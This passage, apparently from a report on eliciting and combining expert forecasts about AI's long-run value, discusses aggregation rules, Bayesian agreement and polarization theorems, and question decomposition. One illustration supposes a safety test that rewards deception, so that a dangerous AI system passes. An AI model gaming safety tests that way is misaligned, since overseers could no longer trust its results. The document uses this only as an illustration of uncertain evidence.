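| Machines can do all tasks | Mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Machines can do all occupations | Mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The two questions are nearly the same, but their answers are decades apart. The combined date for an 80% chance is earlier than the date for either question alone, mainly because Adamczewski also switched from means to medians. The median always gave a more concentrated distribution than the mean. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it partly because it gives the same result whether applied to probabilities or to years.

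The other rules did not work on these data. When asked how many years it would take for full automation of occupations to become 10% likely, respondents gave a median answer of 40 years, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to about 508,000 years, so quantile averaging would have put the event in the remote future. The geometric mean of odds, which is the logarithmic pool for a yes-or-no event, failed because many people had answered 0% or 100%.

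Adamczewski tried replacing the most extreme probabilities with milder ones before taking the geometric mean. Raising every probability below about 10% to 10% and lowering every one above about 90% to 90% made the result match the ordinary mean. Adamczewski considers this an extreme adjustment, since the survey had asked people for the years by which they would assign 10% and 90% probability.

The choice of curve made much less difference. One respondent gave a 90% chance of automation within 150 years, and the gamma curve turned this into 99.98%. But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that passed through every answer, the combined forecast hardly changed. This is reassuring for forecasts of dates, but not for estimates of AI's mean value, which depend much more on the tails.

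For the years 2080 and 2100, the answers about occupations form two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. Averaging them would give a probability that few respondents hold. Adamczewski's most confident recommendation, which doesn't require choosing a rule, is to show the range of answers next to the combined forecast. For automation by 2048, for example, a quarter of experts gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%.

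### Whether to combine the camps at all

Some researchers would not combine the forecasts. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has interviewed many climate experts, thinks it is generally better to display the range of their judgments than to combine them. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he warns that the combined distribution may not represent anyone's view if the experts have very different models of how the world works. In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, Keith (1996) argues that difficulty in combining opinions is a sign that analysts should try another kind of analysis. He thinks too much climate research seems designed for a benevolent world dictator who needs one set of numbers for a cost-benefit calculation.

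Morgan also advises against using combined distributions as inputs to a non-linear model. The danger is greatest when the model has several inputs. Suppose a model multiplies two numbers. Expert A thinks they are 10 and 1, and expert B thinks they are 1 and 10, so both expect an answer of 10. If the analyst pools each input separately and treats the inputs as independent, the average answer is 5.5 × 5.5, or about 30. With only one input, the linear pool is safe, because the model's expected output is the average of the experts' expected outputs.

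The case for a single distribution is partly practical. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, a health economics paper, notes that a larger model often needs one distribution for each input, and that running every expert's view separately can produce too many scenarios. Five uncertain inputs with two camps each already give 32 combinations.

Separate results also make it easier for readers to pick the one they prefer. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the AI Impacts survey and found seven that reported a date for full automation. Six gave only the earlier date, which was for tasks, and one gave both dates. The sample is small, but it supports Adamczewski's view that not giving a single headline result doesn't stop readers from creating one.

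Sorting people into camps can also exaggerate their differences. Most respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave some probability to both extremes, so they would not clearly belong to either camp. If an analyst divides them into optimists and pessimists, the two resulting forecasts may look further apart than the views of people near the dividing line are.

A decision-maker doesn't always need to settle the dispute, however. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, suggests using differing expert judgments separately to see how each affects the assessment. Suppose an official can go ahead with AI development, go ahead with a safeguard that halves any loss but lowers every outcome's value by 2, or stop, which has a value of zero. The table shows the mean for each option.

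| Option | According to A | According to B | Linear pool, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | +80 | −80 | 0 |
| Go ahead with the safeguard | +83 | −37 | +23 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both experts prefer going ahead with the safeguard to going ahead without it, so the official can rule out the latter without weighting the experts. But A would go ahead with the safeguard, and B would stop. Going ahead with it is better if A's weight is above 37/120, or about 31%, so either choice still implies a judgment about whether A's weight is above that threshold.

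An analyst can therefore report both camps' distributions, the linear pool, and the weight at which the decision changes. This is more useful to officials than a pooled distribution alone or two forecasts with no way to choose between them. If officials only need to know whether A deserves more than 31% of the weight, they may be able to agree on that without settling on an exact weight.

If A and B disagree about facts, the weight is roughly the probability that A is right, and track records may help set it. If they disagree about whether the loss of future generations counts, track records can't help, and the weight reflects how much influence each moral view should have on the decision. The official should say so instead of presenting the pooled result as a forecast.

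## Why shared evidence can drive rational people apart

Two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and end up further apart. According to several well-known theorems, new evidence should bring rational people together, but the theorems depend on conditions that experts on the long-run value of AI probably don't meet. An official who can't decide how much weight to give two camps of these experts may therefore find that new evidence doesn't bring them together.

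In this literature, "rational" usually means Bayesian. A Bayesian starts with a set of probabilities, called a prior, and revises it according to how likely the evidence would be under each possibility. If the evidence is three times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false, the odds on the claim triple. Someone who started at 50% moves to 75%, which is called their posterior probability.

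### Theorems about agreement

In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two Bayesians have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that two Bayesians with the same prior can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their probabilities.

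Suppose someone draws one of nine cards, numbered 1 to 9, at random, and Anna and Ben want to know the chance that it is a 3 or a 4. Anna knows only whether the card is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben knows only whether it is in 1–4, is in 5–8, or is the 9. The card is a 1, so Anna announces 1/3 and Ben announces 1/2. From Ben's answer, Anna learns that the card is 4 or lower. If her group were 4–6, she would now know that the card was the 4 and would announce 1. She repeats 1/3 instead, so Ben learns that the card is a 1, 2 or 3. He moves to 1/3 as well, and they now agree after sharing only their probabilities.

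The theorem requires a common prior, so Anna and Ben must have started from the same probabilities before either saw anything. That is easy to arrange with cards, but nobody knows what the common prior for the value of advanced AI would be. The theorem also requires each person to trust the other's reasoning. Ben could learn from Anna's second announcement only because he was sure she had worked out what his answer implied.

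David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people with different priors watch the same endless stream of data, their probabilities for what they will see next almost certainly converge, as long as neither rules out anything the other thinks possible. But the theorem covers only predictions of future data, and it sets no limit on how long convergence takes. Two experts could come to agree on every benchmark score for the next decade and still disagree about whether what follows will be good.

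A third result applies after a single piece of evidence. *Polarization and Ambiguity* (Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff, 2011) considers two people who disagree about a quantity that can take a finite number of values, such as a child's reading ability. One is an optimist, meaning they give at least as high a chance of exceeding any given threshold as the pessimist does. The two polarize if the evidence moves the optimist's whole distribution up and the pessimist's whole distribution down. The paper proves that this can't happen if both are Bayesians who give some probability to the same values and agree on how likely the evidence would be under each value.

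The proof uses the fact that a Bayesian's probability for a value rises when the evidence is more likely under that value than it is on average across all values, weighted by that person's prior. If the optimist's distribution moves up, the best value can't lose probability and the worst can't gain any, so the evidence must be at least as likely under the best value as under the worst. If the pessimist's distribution moves down, the reverse must hold. Both can hold only if the evidence is equally likely under the two extremes, and then neither person's probability for either extreme changes. The same argument applies to the next-best and next-worst values, and so on through the rest, so neither distribution can have moved.

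### A second thing to be unsure about

The last theorem fails if the evidence depends on something besides the quantity in dispute. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, give the example of an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Two spectators see the board and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and becomes more confident that Smith is the stronger player, while the other thinks Jones is playing white and becomes more confident that Jones is stronger. They agree about chess, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

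Jern and colleagues worked out when shared evidence can drive apart two people who agree on how the relevant factors are connected and differ only in their starting probabilities. If the factors they disagree about can affect the evidence only through the hypothesis, both people must revise their belief in it in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions if one of those factors, such as who is playing white in chess, can also affect the evidence in another way.

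The same rule applies to people who move towards each other, since they also move in opposite directions. If an optimist and a pessimist can both reasonably move towards the middle after seeing the same report, there must be a second factor, and they could reasonably have moved apart if they had started with different beliefs about it. Jern and colleagues also chose the probabilities at random, 20,000 times for each of several set-ups, and the two people moved apart in 5% to 12% of cases. This simulation can't measure how often people move apart in real life, but it shows that the effect doesn't require a carefully rigged example.

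Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, study a case in which the second factor is essential. In their model, the right choice depends on whether two hidden facts match. To apply this to AI, suppose the future will go well if the more careful of two companies is the first to build advanced AI, and badly otherwise. Private evidence makes one expert 80% sure that company A is the careful one, and another expert 80% sure that it is company B. Both think the two companies are equally likely to be first, so both give a good outcome a 50% chance.

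Then public news makes both of them 90% sure that company A will be first. Her probability of a good outcome rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, and his falls to 26%. As more such news arrives, their probabilities move further apart, approaching 80% and 20%, even though they agree about the news. Their probabilities would converge only if they also had public evidence about which company is careful.

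Andreoni and Mylovanov tested the model in a laboratory, where they could give everyone the same prior. In the last round, participants saw all of the others' earlier choices, which was enough to work out the others' private evidence and agree. A sizable minority still held opposing views. On average, people gave their own information more than twice as much weight as information inferred from other people's choices.

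Much of this came from the roughly 20% of participants who had also made a mistake in the first round, when they took a side although their information gave them no reason to. The rest still favoured their own information, but not by a statistically significant amount. So the experiment is good evidence that some people distrust others' reasoning, which is enough to block the kind of agreement Aumann described. It is weaker evidence that most people distrust others' reasoning.

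Benoît and Dubra (2019) argue in *Apparent Bias* that we should expect unbiased people to polarize in many of the situations where researchers have found polarization. Their theory also identifies situations in which mixed evidence should not polarize people, and some experiments confirm this prediction.

### Uncertainty about what the evidence means

Sometimes the second factor is the reliability of the evidence. Suppose a company runs the same safety test on its AI system thousands of times. If the test works, a safe system passes 70% of the time and a dangerous one 30%. If the test rewards deception, these figures are reversed. When the pass rate settles at 70%, either the system is safe and the test works, or the system is dangerous and the test rewards deception.

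| | Safe, before | Test works, before | Safe, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 60% | 90% | 93% |
| Pessimist | 40% | 30% | 22% |

For the optimist, the odds of the first explanation are 0.6 × 0.9 to 0.4 × 0.1, or 13.5 to 1. For the pessimist, they are 0.4 × 0.3 to 0.6 × 0.7, or 2 to 7. Both now predict that the system will pass 70% of future tests, as Blackwell and Dubins would expect. But they are much further apart on whether it is safe, and repeating the same test won't change that.

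This example depends on the experts having serious doubts about the test. If both had been 99% sure that it worked, they would have ended close together, at 99.3% and 98.5%. But Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed in 2016 that even a vanishingly small uncertainty about how likely each signal is can leave people in substantial disagreement after an infinite amount of data.

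### Moving apart on every issue at once

In most of these examples, people polarize on one question because they are unsure about another. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) proves that two Bayesians can polarize on every question at the same time, and that the polarization can last no matter how much evidence of the same kind they see.

Danenberg's example is about economic and immigration policy, but its numbers apply equally well to whether AI will be good or bad for people's health and for their political freedom. In that version, the experts learn that AI will be either good for both or bad for both, but not which.

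| | Both bad | Only health good | Only freedom good | Both good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist, before | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Pessimist, after | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Optimist, before | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Optimist, after | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |

The pessimist's probability that AI will be bad for health rises from 5/8 to 3/4, and so does the probability that it will be bad for freedom. The optimist's probabilities both fall from 3/8 to 1/4. The experts move apart because the evidence rules out the cases where AI is good for one and bad for the other, which had kept their probabilities closer. If they had instead learned that AI would be good for exactly one of the two, both experts would have moved to 50% on each question.

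Danenberg also identifies which evidence can cause lasting polarization on two issues. The possibilities the evidence leaves open and the possibilities it rules out must each include the best and worst values on both issues. The evidence can't point decisively to a good or bad future overall, or show that a high value on one issue always comes with a low value on the other. For two yes-or-no issues, only evidence that they go together can cause lasting polarization. When the issues have more possible values, other kinds of evidence can also cause it. For three or more issues, nobody has a complete list of conditions.

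Shared evidence can polarize rational people only so far. In the table, both experts double their probability that AI will be good for both health and freedom, and both double their probability that it will be bad for both. They polarize on each issue, but they move in the same direction on these combinations. Danenberg proves that no piece of evidence can push two Bayesians' entire joint distributions in opposite directions, which extends the theorem of Baliga and colleagues to any number of dimensions. A single piece of evidence can still cause an intermediate kind of polarization, on every question of the form "will the future be at least this good in all these ways?", but this can't last under an endless stream of evidence.

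The combinations matter because an expert has to turn several issues into one value. If health and freedom each count as 1 when they go well, and the total value is their sum, the pessimist's mean falls from 0.75 to 0.5 and the optimist's rises from 1.25 to 1.5. If instead a future counts as 1 when it has both and 0 otherwise, both means double, from 0.125 to 0.25 for the pessimist and from 0.375 to 0.75 for the optimist. The same evidence therefore lowers the pessimist's mean under the first view of what is valuable and raises it under the second.

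### Evidence about size alone

The value of AI has two dimensions, sign and size, even if nobody splits it into issues. Suppose the possible outcomes are −100, −1, +1 and +100. An optimist gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and a pessimist gives them 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The optimist's mean is 10.1 and the pessimist's is −10.1.

Both then see evidence that is nine times as likely if AI's effects will be large, whether good or bad. To update, each multiplies the probabilities of −100 and +100 by nine and rescales the four numbers to sum to one. The optimist now has 0.36, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.54, and the pessimist has the same numbers in reverse order. The chance of a positive outcome is still 60% for the optimist and 40% for the pessimist. But the means are now 18.02 and −18.02, so the gap between them has grown from about 20 to 36.

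The arithmetic is simple when sign and size are independent, as they are here. If p is the probability of a positive outcome, then

mean = (2p − 1) × expected size.

The evidence raised both experts' expected size from 50.5 to 90.1 and multiplied each expert's mean by the same factor. If the large outcomes had a size of one million instead of 100, the means would have moved from about ±100,000 to ±180,000.

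This doesn't contradict the theorem of Baliga and colleagues, even though both experts are Bayesians, there is only one quantity, and they agree on what the evidence means. The theorem is about whole distributions moving in one direction, and the experts' distributions didn't move that way. The table shows the chance each expert gives to an outcome at least as good as each threshold.

| | At least −1 | At least +1 | At least +100 |
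|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist, before | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Optimist, after | 64% | 60% | 54% |
| Pessimist, before | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| Pessimist, after | 46% | 40% | 36% |

Both distributions spread outwards. The optimist's distribution did not move up, because that would require that none of these chances fall, and the chance of avoiding the worst outcome drops from 80% to 64%. The pessimist's did not move down, because the chance of the best outcome rises from 20% to 36%. The means separate because the optimist had more probability on the good side to multiply, and the pessimist had more on the bad side.

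Economists have confused the two kinds of movement before. In 2007, Avinash Dixit and Jörgen Weibull introduced the definition of polarization that Baliga and colleagues use. Danenberg notes that Dixit and Weibull's own examples don't meet that definition, because only the averages move apart.

A pessimist's mean can even fall after good news. Suppose the evidence is ten times as likely if the outcome will be +100 as if it will be small, and nine times as likely if it will be −100. The pessimist's probability of a positive outcome rises from 40% to 42%, but the mean falls from −10.1 to −13.5. Someone who heard only the two means might accuse the pessimist of distorting the evidence.

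Rapid progress in AI may be evidence mostly about the size of AI's effects, and less about whether those effects will be good or bad (their sign). The LEAP panel, for instance, expects rapid progress to bring both longer lives and a higher risk of catastrophe. If progress is mostly evidence about size, optimists and pessimists who watch the same breakthroughs should expect their estimates of AI's value to move apart, at least until they learn something about the sign. An interviewer can distinguish this from a dispute about what the breakthroughs show by asking about sign and size separately, but not by asking only for the mean.

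### Foreseeing your own change of mind

In all these models, an outsider who knows what the evidence will be can predict that two people will polarize, but neither of them can predict which way their own view will move. This is because a Bayesian's current probability always equals the average of the probabilities they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is (the martingale property).

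A Bayesian's current probability for a claim equals the average of the probabilities they might have after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each is. Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to have a 70% chance of heads. One toss has a 60% chance of landing heads, which would lower your probability that the coin is fair from 50% to 41.7%, and a 40% chance of landing tails, which would raise it to 62.5%. The weighted average is 0.6 × 41.7% + 0.4 × 62.5% = 50%.

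Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, thinks real people often violate this. In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. Most students at Oxford accepted a certain distinction in the philosophy of language, and most at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no opinion, but he could predict which opinion he would form at each university, even though his choice of university was not evidence about language.

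Dorst's more formal example is a young American, Nathan, who is 50% sure that abortion is wrong and 50% sure that guns increase safety. He sees no connection between the two claims, so he gives a 50% chance that they are both true or both false. He thinks there is at least a 40% chance that he will become a Republican who is at least 70% sure that both are true, and at least a 40% chance that he will become a Democrat who is at least 70% sure that both are false. So he should expect his future probability that the claims are both true or both false to be at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, which is higher than his current 50%.

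The obvious objection is that this makes Nathan irrational. If he expects to be more confident once he is better informed, he already has a reason to be more confident now. If he expects to become more confident without good reason, he is predicting his own bias.

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst replies that the first half of this objection assumes that rational people always know how they should respond to their evidence. But evidence can be ambiguous, meaning that it is reasonable to be unsure how confident it should make you. Suppose a rational update is one you would expect to improve your accuracy and decisions. Dorst proves that you can then rationally expect your opinion to move in a particular direction when the evidence is ambiguous, but not otherwise.

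In the main example, a word puzzle, someone tosses a fair coin and shows Haley a string of letters with gaps, such as P_A_ET. The gaps can be filled to make a word if the coin landed heads, but not if it landed tails. If Haley thinks of "planet", she knows that the coin landed heads. If she finds no word, she can't be sure how much to lower her confidence in heads, because she may be missing something obvious. Dorst supposes that she finds the word half the time when there is one, and that she is sensitive to whether a string looks like a word, although she can't tell for certain whether it does. The table compares her rational probability of heads with that of a standard Bayesian who learns only whether the search succeeded.

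| Case | Chance of the case | Standard Bayesian | Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12 |

Haley is never less accurate than the standard Bayesian, and she is more accurate when she misses a word. But before she looks at the string, she can calculate that her probability of heads will average about 58% afterward. Someone who gets solvable strings when the coin lands tails should expect to become more confident of tails, on average.

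Dorst tested this with four coins per person. Participants who got solvable strings when a coin landed heads ended with an average confidence in heads of 57.7%, while those who got them when it landed tails ended at 36.3%. The gap was much smaller between groups who saw marbles drawn from an urn, where the evidence was just as lopsided but easy to interpret. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that participants responded rationally or could have predicted how their confidence would shift.

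A drift from 50% to 58% is much smaller than the shifts in people's political opinions. Dorst gets larger changes by repeating the puzzle with hundreds of independent coins. If Haley's average confidence that a coin landed heads rises to 58%, she must become nearly certain that more than half of them did. She started out 50% sure of this, and she could have predicted the change.

At this point the guarantee of accuracy fails. If someone is 90% sure that they will later be 90% confident of a claim, and expects that later opinion to be at least as accurate as their present one, they must already be at least 81% confident. Dorst therefore weakens the requirement, so that each step only has to improve Haley's expected accuracy about the things she cares about, such as how the coins landed. Haley forgets each string after working on it. She would accept each step when it came, but at the start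 she would have refused the whole series. Dorst acknowledges that some readers will reject this and insist on the stronger requirement. That seems reasonable, because most people would call a process biased if they expected it to mislead them in the end.

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a LessWrong post, rejects even the single step. It argues that Haley either observes that the string looks like a word or she doesn't. Once she has a prior over everything she might observe, including vague impressions, no ambiguity remains and the martingale property holds again. Real people can't track so many probabilities, so they will sometimes violate the property, but the post treats this as a failing to correct.

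A reader commenting on the post argues that someone could make money from Haley. If she expects her probability of heads to rise from 50% to 52%, a bettor could buy a bet on heads for 50 cents now and the right to a later bet on tails for 48 cents, and be sure to collect a dollar. The argument doesn't quite work, because Haley has no reason to sell the second bet for 48 cents today, when she thinks tails is 50% likely.

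But suppose the bettor waits and buys the second bet at whatever price she then thinks is fair. In Dorst's model, the bettor loses 17 cents when there is no word, gains 17 cents when she misses one and gains 50 cents when she finds one. The average profit is about 8 cents per puzzle, so the bettor would almost certainly come out ahead over many puzzles. Dorst's proof that nobody can exploit such a person covers bets whose terms are fixed beforehand, but not bets whose prices change with her opinions.

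The disagreement comes down to whether Haley can treat her own confidence as evidence. In the model, her rational probability is 2/3 only when there is a word she has missed, so if she could notice that it was 2/3, she would know there was one. Dorst replies that she may know how confident she is without knowing how confident she ought to be, just as a humble person may not be sure that they are humble. The critics think she must be able to take into account whatever is influencing her.

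An interviewer can use the martingale property as a check by asking an expert who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe what probability they expect to give in a year. If their possible answers, weighted by likelihood, average 20%, a standard Bayesian would tell them to move to 20% now. Dorst would first ask whether they expect next year's evidence to be easier to interpret when it points one way than when it points the other.

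### How to tell rational polarization from bias

In the best-known experiment on polarization, published in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies. One found that the death penalty deters crime, and the other found that it doesn't. After reading both, the supporters believed more strongly in deterrence and the opponents believed in it less.

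The participants also thought that the study they agreed with was better. Ratings of how well each study was done, and how convincing it was, differed by around 2.5 points on a 17-point scale depending on the reader's side. Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted this, since it is sensible to doubt a report of a miracle cure for cancer, but they objected that people then used the evidence they had discounted to strengthen the belief that had led them to discount it. Ross later wrote with Craig Anderson that such polarization was "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable".

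Jern and colleagues imagined a case in which the same two studies push a supporter and an opponent of the death penalty further apart. Suppose the supporter is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree. The supporter also assumes that studies find the truth 90% of the time when the expert consensus is right, but only half the time when it is wrong, because researchers lean towards what they already believe. One positive and one negative study, in a given order, then have a 25% chance of appearing if the consensus is wrong and a 9% chance if it is right. The mixed results are therefore evidence that the consensus is wrong. The supporter thinks a wrong consensus is probably one that denies deterrence, so their confidence in deterrence rises from 80% to 88%. An opponent who starts with the opposite beliefs about deterrence and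 the consensus falls from 20% to 12%.

In a second reconstruction, people consider how strong the deterrent effect is on a scale from 1 to 4. One study points to 1 and the other to 4, so they can't both be right. A supporter who thought a very strong effect was much more likely than a very weak one dismisses the first study as a fluke, and their confidence rises from 80% to about 85%.

Both accounts also reproduce most of what happened between the two studies. After reading only one, supporters and opponents usually moved in the same direction, but each group moved further when the study agreed with them. The one exception is that supporters who read the positive study first became slightly more confident after the negative one, when both accounts predict they would become less confident. Lord, Ross and Lepper didn't report how much the answers varied, so this may be noise. Jern and colleagues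 don't claim that the participants reasoned in either way. Nobody asked the participants what they assumed about researchers, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the participants were biased.

The same problem affects later work. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2015) had people read identical summaries of research. More than half moved further from the average belief, which the three researchers describe as inconsistent with Bayesian updating. That holds if the readers agreed on what each summary would imply, but it might not if they differed in how much they trusted the research.

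To get around this, Jern and colleagues ran an experiment in which they supplied the assumptions. They invented four diseases, two in each of two classes, showed 417 people how common each disease was, and asked which class a patient's disease belonged to. Participants then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, the first result pointed to a common disease in the class they already favoured and the second to a rare disease in the other class, so a Bayesian would dismiss the second result and become more confident. In another, the rare disease was in the favoured class, so a Bayesian would become less confident. In a control condition, the results should have cancelled out.

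When participants also had to say which test was more likely to be right, 43% became more confident in the first condition, compared with 22% in the control condition. In the second condition, 63% became less confident, compared with 39%. A biased reader should have found support for their first opinion in every condition, so these differences are evidence that people paid attention to the probabilities. Many still gave the wrong response. Without the extra question, the most common reaction in the first condition was to become less confident.

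Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the experiment with 314 Americans and measured both the direction and the size of changes in belief. An ideal Bayesian in the first condition would have gone from 65% to 83%. In that condition, 45% of participants became confident, compared with 31% in the control condition, but the average change was about the same in both. In the best-fitting model, a person can keep only two possibilities in mind at once. Limited attention therefore made people polarize less than an ideal Bayesian would have, although it is commonly used to explain polarization.

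In a second study, with 1,206 people, Gelpí and colleagues gave some participants a motive for bias. One of the two answers would mean a 5% increase in their taxes. This had no significant effect on how people revised their beliefs. Politics did affect their starting beliefs. Liberals and moderates were more likely than conservatives to blame human activity for acid lakes and soil, regardless of the background figures. If this holds more widely, researchers looking for bias should pay more attention to where people's priors come from. But a small imaginary tax increase is a weaker motive than a career or reputation built on a view about AI.

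Danenberg points out that, given the theorems, a non-Bayesian explanation is likely if two people's probabilities move in opposite directions for both of the extreme combinations. In the example of health and freedom, the optimist would raise the probability of "both good" and lower that of "both bad", while the pessimist would do the reverse. Surveys that ask about one issue at a time can't detect this. The test assumes that the list of combinations covers everything that affects the evidence. Otherwise, two experts who split this way might both be reasoning well but disagree about a third factor, such as whether the source is honest.

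Baliga and colleagues predict a different pattern for people who dislike unknown odds and choose their forecasts partly to limit the damage if they are wrong. Such people can polarize after middling evidence, but never after the strongest possible evidence in either direction. Polarization after the strongest evidence would therefore need another explanation.

The most direct test is to ask experts, before the evidence arrives, for their current probabilities and how likely they think the evidence is under each outcome. Suppose an expert gives a 40% chance that AI will turn out well, and says that a certain result in next year's safety tests is 60% likely if it will and 30% likely if it won't. If that result appears, the expert should move to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.18) = 57%. An expert who drops to 35% instead either has changed their mind about what the result means or is resisting it, and the interviewer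 can ask which. If a second expert said beforehand that the same result was more likely if AI would turn out badly, the two should move in opposite directions, and the interviewer should ask what other disagreement leads them to interpret the test so differently.

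## Breaking the question into parts

When two experts interpret the same safety test in opposite ways, they usually disagree about something else too, and an interviewer can look for that disagreement through decomposition. This means splitting a question into parts, estimating each part, and recombining the estimates. Supporters of decomposition claim that the recombined estimate will be more accurate than a direct guess, and that people who disagree about the whole will move closer together as they work through the parts. Either claim could be true without the other, because panel members can agree on a wrong number, or become more accurate while their estimates spread out.

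### How errors combine in a product

Most decompositions multiply. To estimate how much Polaroid film Americans used in 1970, for example, one could multiply the number of families, the share of families with a Polaroid camera, and the number of packs each of them used. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, so the errors add up on a logarithmic scale. If there are n factors, the error in each has a standard deviation of s on that scale, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then the error in the product has a standard deviation of

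s√(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

Suppose someone multiplies four estimates, each typically wrong by a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of 3², or 9. If the same bias affects all four, nothing cancels, and the product is wrong by a factor of 3⁴, or 81. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 32. Someone whose direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of 20 would gain from this split only if the correlation is below about 0.29.

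Small errors in the same direction grow when estimates are multiplied. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) point out that if two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. In a later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors, and advises people to split a question only if they can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole.

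Errors in estimates about AI are likely to be correlated. Someone who is too optimistic about technology may overestimate how capable AI will become, how quickly people will adopt it, and how much good it will do once adopted.

### Sums with gains and losses

When an estimate is a product of positive factors, an error in one factor can change its size but not its sign. The net value of AI's effects can be positive or negative, so it needs a sum over branches instead. For example, an interviewer can ask first whether the value is positive or negative, and then how large it is. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) studies how the number of branches affects the precision of this kind of forecast.

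Suppose AI's effects are worth +50 without a catastrophe and −1,000 with one.

| Chance of catastrophe | Mean value |
|---|---|
| 4% | +8 |
| 5% | −2.5 |
| 6% | −13 |

Few experts could explain why they chose 4% rather than 6%, but that choice determines whether AI looks good or bad on average. Doubling both values is a much larger change, yet it would not affect the sign of the average.

*The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, a 1988 paper by Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, models how random errors in the parts affect the recombined answer. The general idea is easy to see with two branches. Let p be the probability of the first branch, v₁ and v₂ the estimates in the two branches, and s₁, s₂ and sₚ the standard deviations of the errors in v₁, v₂ and p. If the errors are independent, the variance of the error in the total is approximately

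p²s₁² + (1 − p)²s₂² + (v₁ − v₂)²sₚ².

Suppose an expert can estimate the probability of an event directly or split the question into two equally likely branches. Every estimate they give, including those for the parts, has a typical error of 10 percentage points. If the event has a 60% chance in one branch and a 40% chance in the other, splitting the question reduces the typical error to about 7 points. If the chances are 95% and 5%, splitting raises it to about 11, because an error in the estimated probability of each branch now has a much larger effect on the result.

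The last term of the formula is largest when the branches have very different values, as gains and losses do. In the example with a 4% chance of catastrophe, a 20% error in the size of the gain changes the mean by 9.6, and a 20% error in the size of the loss changes it by 8. An error of two percentage points in the probability changes it by 21. So splitting the question by sign probably won't reduce random errors much. The split is still useful because it shows which probability the answer depends on.

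Splitting by branches has worked on questions with less at stake. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, by Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, reports two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. The students gave either a direct probability or probabilities conditional on a related event. The conditional answers, once recombined, were more accurate than the direct ones and changed less when the students took the questionnaire again.

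### Tests on quantities with known answers

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students at the University of Pennsylvania up to five questions with known answers, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half of the students answered directly, and the others estimated parts that the researchers had chosen. Splitting the question gave significantly more accurate estimates in nine of 13 comparisons across three groups of students, and very slightly less accurate estimates in only one.

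Splitting a question into parts helped most when students knew least about the topic. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of split answers. The benefit varied a lot between groups, however. Splitting the tobacco question reduced the median error from a factor of 103 to a factor of 2 in one group, but only from a factor of 9 to a factor of 6 in another. Each version had only about 25 answers per group.

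The students did not have to invent the parts, which may be the hardest step. In a small follow-up, 11 people who split two questions themselves did worse on both than 11 people who received them already split, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that splitting helps only when the answer is both uncertain and very large, because people have poor intuitions about large numbers. For example, the 1975 paper had reported that students sent 66.5 billion postcards to a radio contest, instead of 66.5 million, and other papers repeated the figure without question. MacGregor and Armstrong gave ten questions to 280 people recruited through newspaper advertisements. The table gives the typical error as a factor, so 5 means five times too high or too low. The spread is the ratio of the 75th percentile of people's answers to the 25th.

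| Question | Error, direct | Error, split | Spread, direct | Spread, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 | 10 | 138 |
| Bank failures | 10 | 20 | 42 | 55 |
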